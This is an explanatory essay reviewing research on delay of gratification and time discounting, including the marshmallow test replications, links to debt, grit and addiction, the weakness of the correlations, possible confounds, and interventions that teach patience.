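The most famous measure of patience is Mischel's test, in which a young child can have one treat now or a better one if she waits. She has to keep choosing to wait, often with the treats in front of her, and can give up at any moment. This differs from a discounting task, where a person who picks $80 in ten days decides once and can then forget about it. The child's success may depend on whether she thinks to look away or trusts the adult to come back, as well as on how much she values the later treat. Psychologists call the ability to keep waiting delay of gratification. *Delay of Gratification, Delay Discounting and their Associations with Age* (Göllner, Ballhausen and colleagues, 2018) treats discounting tasks as a simplified version of delay of gratification that concentrates on money, and reports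 separate measurements of the two in people from childhood to old age.

The test became famous because of how the children did later in life. Shoda, Mischel and Peake (1990), in *Predicting Adolescent Cognitive and Self-Regulatory Competencies from Preschool Delay of Gratification*, found that children who had waited longer at a Stanford University preschool later did better on the SAT, the American college entrance test. The correlations were 0.42 for the verbal part and 0.57 for the mathematical part. These are high for a 15-minute test, but they came from only 35 children, all of whom had seen the treats while they waited and had been given no advice on how to resist them. With a sample this small, the true correlation for the mathematical part could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.75.

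In *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) repeated the analysis with a much larger and more varied group, concentrating on children whose mothers had not completed college. Each extra minute a child waited at about age four and a half was associated with school achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at age 15. This link was half as strong as in the original studies, and it shrank by another two-thirds when they compared children with similar families, homes and early cognitive ability.

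Most of the difference in achievement was between children who waited at least 20 seconds and those who didn't. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the test measures small differences in willpower, because if it did, a child who gives up after five minutes should do clearly better than one who gives up after one. The links with behavior at 15 were even weaker.

Defenders of the test can argue that these comparisons control for too much. If the ability to pay attention helps a child both to wait and to solve puzzles, then controlling for cognitive ability removes part of what the test is meant to measure. This is a good reason not to treat the remaining link as the whole effect of self-control. Even so, the test would be of little practical use to a teacher who already knew a child's family background and test scores, because she would learn little more from watching the child wait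 for a marshmallow.

*Delay of gratification and adult outcomes* (Sperber, Vandell and colleagues, 2024) reports even weaker links at age 26, based on 702 of these children. Those who had waited longer had slightly more education (correlation 0.17) and a slightly lower body mass index (−0.17). Once the researchers adjusted for background, almost none of the links with achievement, health or behavior differed clearly from zero.

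### Debt, grit and household finance

Keidel and colleagues list studies in which steep discounters spent less time looking for a good job, had slower wage growth, borrowed more on credit cards and were more likely to default on loans. According to Cohen and colleagues, Meier and Sprenger found in 2010 that present-biased people were more likely to carry credit card debt, whereas how people discounted between two future dates was unrelated to such debt. This fits the β-δ model well, because a person with a low β borrows for things she wants today and intends to repay the debt next month, whatever her δ.

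The same model predicts that people who are less patient about the near future than about the distant future will want help with saving. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered people in the Philippines a savings account that restricted withdrawals, and those with this pattern of patience were 12.5 percentage points more likely to use it. However, the difference was only marginally significant, and patience was measured with hypothetical questions.

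Much of what people call patience in everyday life sounds more like grit, the psychological term for persisting with long-term goals when it is hard. König-Kersting and Trautmann (2025), in *Grit, discounting, & time inconsistency*, measured both grit and discounting in a representative sample of the Dutch population. In the discounting task, 3,421 people said how long they would wait for €115 instead of taking €100 in five weeks. About one in eleven had a chance of real payment. The median person would wait roughly 11 weeks beyond the five-week date for the extra €15, a discount rate of 63 percent a year on the logarithmic definition.

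Grit and impatience were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). People whose discount rates fell with delay were no less consistent in their interests than other people, although falling discount rates and inconsistent interests both seem to involve changing one's mind. Kókai and colleagues found similar results for self-control in their Dutch sample.

König-Kersting and Trautmann then asked people how dissatisfied they were with their financial planning, saving and spending, and scored the answers from 0 to 4. People who were one standard deviation more impatient scored about 0.05 points higher. With demographic controls, the difference fell to 0.03, which could easily be due to chance. People with one standard deviation more grit scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower.

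Grit looks several times as important as discounting, though this may partly reflect how the two were measured. People reported their grit and their dissatisfaction in the same kind of questionnaire, so someone who is generally hard on herself would report less grit and more dissatisfaction. Every payment in the discounting task was at least five weeks away, so the task couldn't detect present bias, the kind of impatience that ought to leave people unhappy with their own spending.

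### Addiction

Psychologists have studied discounting most intensively in people with addictions, because addiction seems to involve the same choice as the standard test. The person can have a smaller reward soon, such as a drink tonight, or a larger one later, such as good health or a steady job.

People with addictions discount more steeply, on average, than people without them. Among addictions that don't involve a drug, the evidence is clearest for gambling. *Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions* (2021) combined 78 studies and found that people with gambling disorder discounted more steeply than healthy people by 0.82 standard deviations. With one person picked at random from each group, the gambler would be the steeper discounter about 72 percent of the time. The true difference may be somewhat smaller, because there were signs that small or unpublished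 studies had affected the results. Results also varied widely between studies.

When the researchers looked at the severity of gambling problems instead of comparing two groups, its correlation with discounting was only 0.22. The correlation was 0.13 for problems with the internet or smartphones and 0.12 for food addiction. Bailey, Romeu and Finn (2021), in *The problems with delay discounting*, cite a similar analysis of addiction severity that found a correlation of 0.14. They ask how discounting can be a "core" process in addiction if it accounts for only 2 percent of the variation in severity.

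Both sets of figures can be correct, because a large gap between two groups explains little of the variation in a population if one group is small. Suppose 1 percent of people have gambling disorder and discount 0.82 standard deviations more steeply than everyone else. The correlation between having the disorder and discounting would then be only about 0.08. Discounting could still be an important difference between people with the disorder and everyone else, even though most steep discounters don't have it.

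Bailey and colleagues' better argument is that people with depression, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia, borderline personality disorder and bulimia also discount more steeply than healthy people, and by broadly similar amounts. Weak self-control may explain steep discounting in addiction, but it doesn't obviously explain it in depression. Steep discounting may instead go with mental illness in general, or different illnesses may cause it in different ways. For example, a depressed man might take the money today because he can't imagine enjoying anything next month.

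The same overlap makes discounting a poor diagnostic test. Even with a gap of 0.82 standard deviations between gamblers and healthy people, the best single cutoff would correctly classify only about 66 percent of each group. Bailey and colleagues point out that a short, free questionnaire about drinking correctly identifies 86 percent of people with alcohol use disorder and 89 percent of those without it.

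### How strong the links are

Discounting is linked to most everyday behavior about as weakly as it is to addiction severity. Cohen and colleagues say it usually explains at most 5 percent of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. With a correlation of that size, guessing that the steeper discounter of two people saves less would be right only 57 percent of the time.

Many links are weaker than that. In 2008, Chabris and colleagues compared discounting with behavior such as exercise, smoking, saving, gambling and paying late fees. Across 20 comparisons, discounting typically explained half of 1 percent of the variation. Still, nearly all the links were in the expected direction, and nothing else in the data, including age, gender and education, predicted these behaviors better. Any single habit is hard to predict because it has many causes. Smoking also depends on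 friends, parents and the price of cigarettes, for example, and bad knees can keep someone from exercising.

Discounting predicts a combination of behaviors better than it predicts a single one. When Chabris and colleagues added several behaviors together, discounting explained about 10 percent of the variation. Chance influences on individual habits tend to cancel out when many habits are combined, as they do with test scores. If 20 habits were unrelated to one another and each correlated 0.07 with discounting, their total would correlate about 0.31 with it. Real habits overlap, so the gain is usually smaller. But a trait with a tiny influence on each of many decisions could make a noticeable difference over a lifetime, as the Swedish registers suggest.

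Better discounting tests would help, but not much, because correcting for the tests' unreliability would raise an observed 5 percent only to about 7.5 percent. Cohen and colleagues also expect a limited improvement, since big decisions depend on many things besides patience.

A correlation of 0.22 can still matter for a population. If patience and wealth both followed a bell curve and had this correlation, the most patient third of people would on average be almost half a standard deviation wealthier than the least patient third. An economist studying inequality could reasonably care about that gap, but a bank that used the same test to decide who gets a loan would misjudge many customers.

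### What else could explain the links

Even a small correlation may overstate what patience does, because other things affect both how people answer the questions and how their lives go.

A shortage of money could explain the link between steep discounting and low wealth. A man who owes money on a credit card at 30 percent a year and can't borrow at a lower rate should take $100 now over $110 in six months, because paying off part of his debt with the $100 will save him about $15 in interest. A researcher would record him as impatient and poor, but his debt explains both. Meier and Sprenger found that people who discounted steeply had lower credit scores, and Cohen and colleagues comment that it is unclear which caused which. The Danish study best addresses this concern, because the link with wealth remained large after the researchers accounted for limits on borrowing.

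Intelligence is harder to dismiss. In a study of American truck drivers, Burks and colleagues found that intelligence correlated 0.14 with β and 0.13 with δ. Even correlations this small could matter. If intelligence also had a correlation of 0.5 with some outcome, it would by itself create a correlation of 0.14 × 0.5, or 0.07, between that outcome and β. That is as large as the typical link that Chabris and colleagues found between discounting and a single habit. In both the Swedish and marshmallow studies, links shrank when researchers took ability into account.

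Education could also teach patience instead of resulting from it. Lee, de Groot and colleagues (2013), in *Age and educational track influence adolescent discounting of delayed rewards*, asked 622 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 17 to choose between €50 later and less money immediately. Older pupils were more patient, but the change with age differed between higher and lower school tracks. A single survey can't show whether the schools influenced the pupils' patience or whether the Dutch system, which sorts children by ability at about 12, put different kinds of children in different tracks.

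In a 2009 study, Audrain-McGovern and colleagues followed 947 adolescents into early adulthood to examine whether an addictive drug itself makes people discount more steeply. Those who discounted one standard deviation more steeply at the start had 11 percent higher odds of taking up smoking, and smoking didn't noticeably change how they discounted. Steep discounting therefore seems to come before smoking, at least at this age, but it raises the risk only slightly. Bailey and colleagues list this study among those that others have cited in support of much stronger claims. The study also doesn't show how many years of heavy drinking or cocaine use would affect discounting.

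### Teaching people to be patient

Experiments can avoid these problems. If researchers make a random half of a group more patient and that half then does better in life, neither intelligence nor family wealth can explain the difference. Laboratory methods for reducing discounting are common, but Bailey and colleagues note that a review of 92 studies left it unclear whether people who discounted less afterward also made better decisions elsewhere.

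The most promising evidence comes from Turkish primary schools. In *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, Alan and Ertac (2018) randomly chose which schools would receive lessons that encouraged children to imagine their future selves and consider the later results of their choices. The children's own teachers gave the lessons. Children who received them made more patient choices when real rewards were at stake, and the difference was still there almost three years later. Results were similar with a second group of children and with other measures of patience.

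The children were also less likely to get a low grade for behavior. This is a more demanding test than their answers, because a child can learn that adults approve of waiting and answer accordingly without changing in any other way. Still, a teacher who has spent weeks giving lessons on patience may look for signs that they worked. The study shows that patience can partly be taught, but not yet that the children will stay in school longer or save more as adults.

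A program can also improve far-sighted behavior without making people more patient. John and Orkin (2022), in *Can Simple Psychological Interventions Increase Preventive Health Investment?*, worked with 3,750 women in rural Kenya, where chlorinating drinking water protects children from diarrhea. Some women practiced visualizing different ways their future might turn out, and others practiced making concrete plans. Both groups also learned about the benefits of chlorine.

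When the researchers tested the water twelve weeks later, more households in both groups were using chlorine, and their children had fewer bouts of diarrhea. The effect on chlorine use lasted almost three years. Yet the women's time preferences had not changed. They had become more confident that they could achieve their goals, and they thought about chlorination more. These mothers presumably cared about their children's health all along, so a discounting test would have been a poor guide to what was keeping them from using chlorine.
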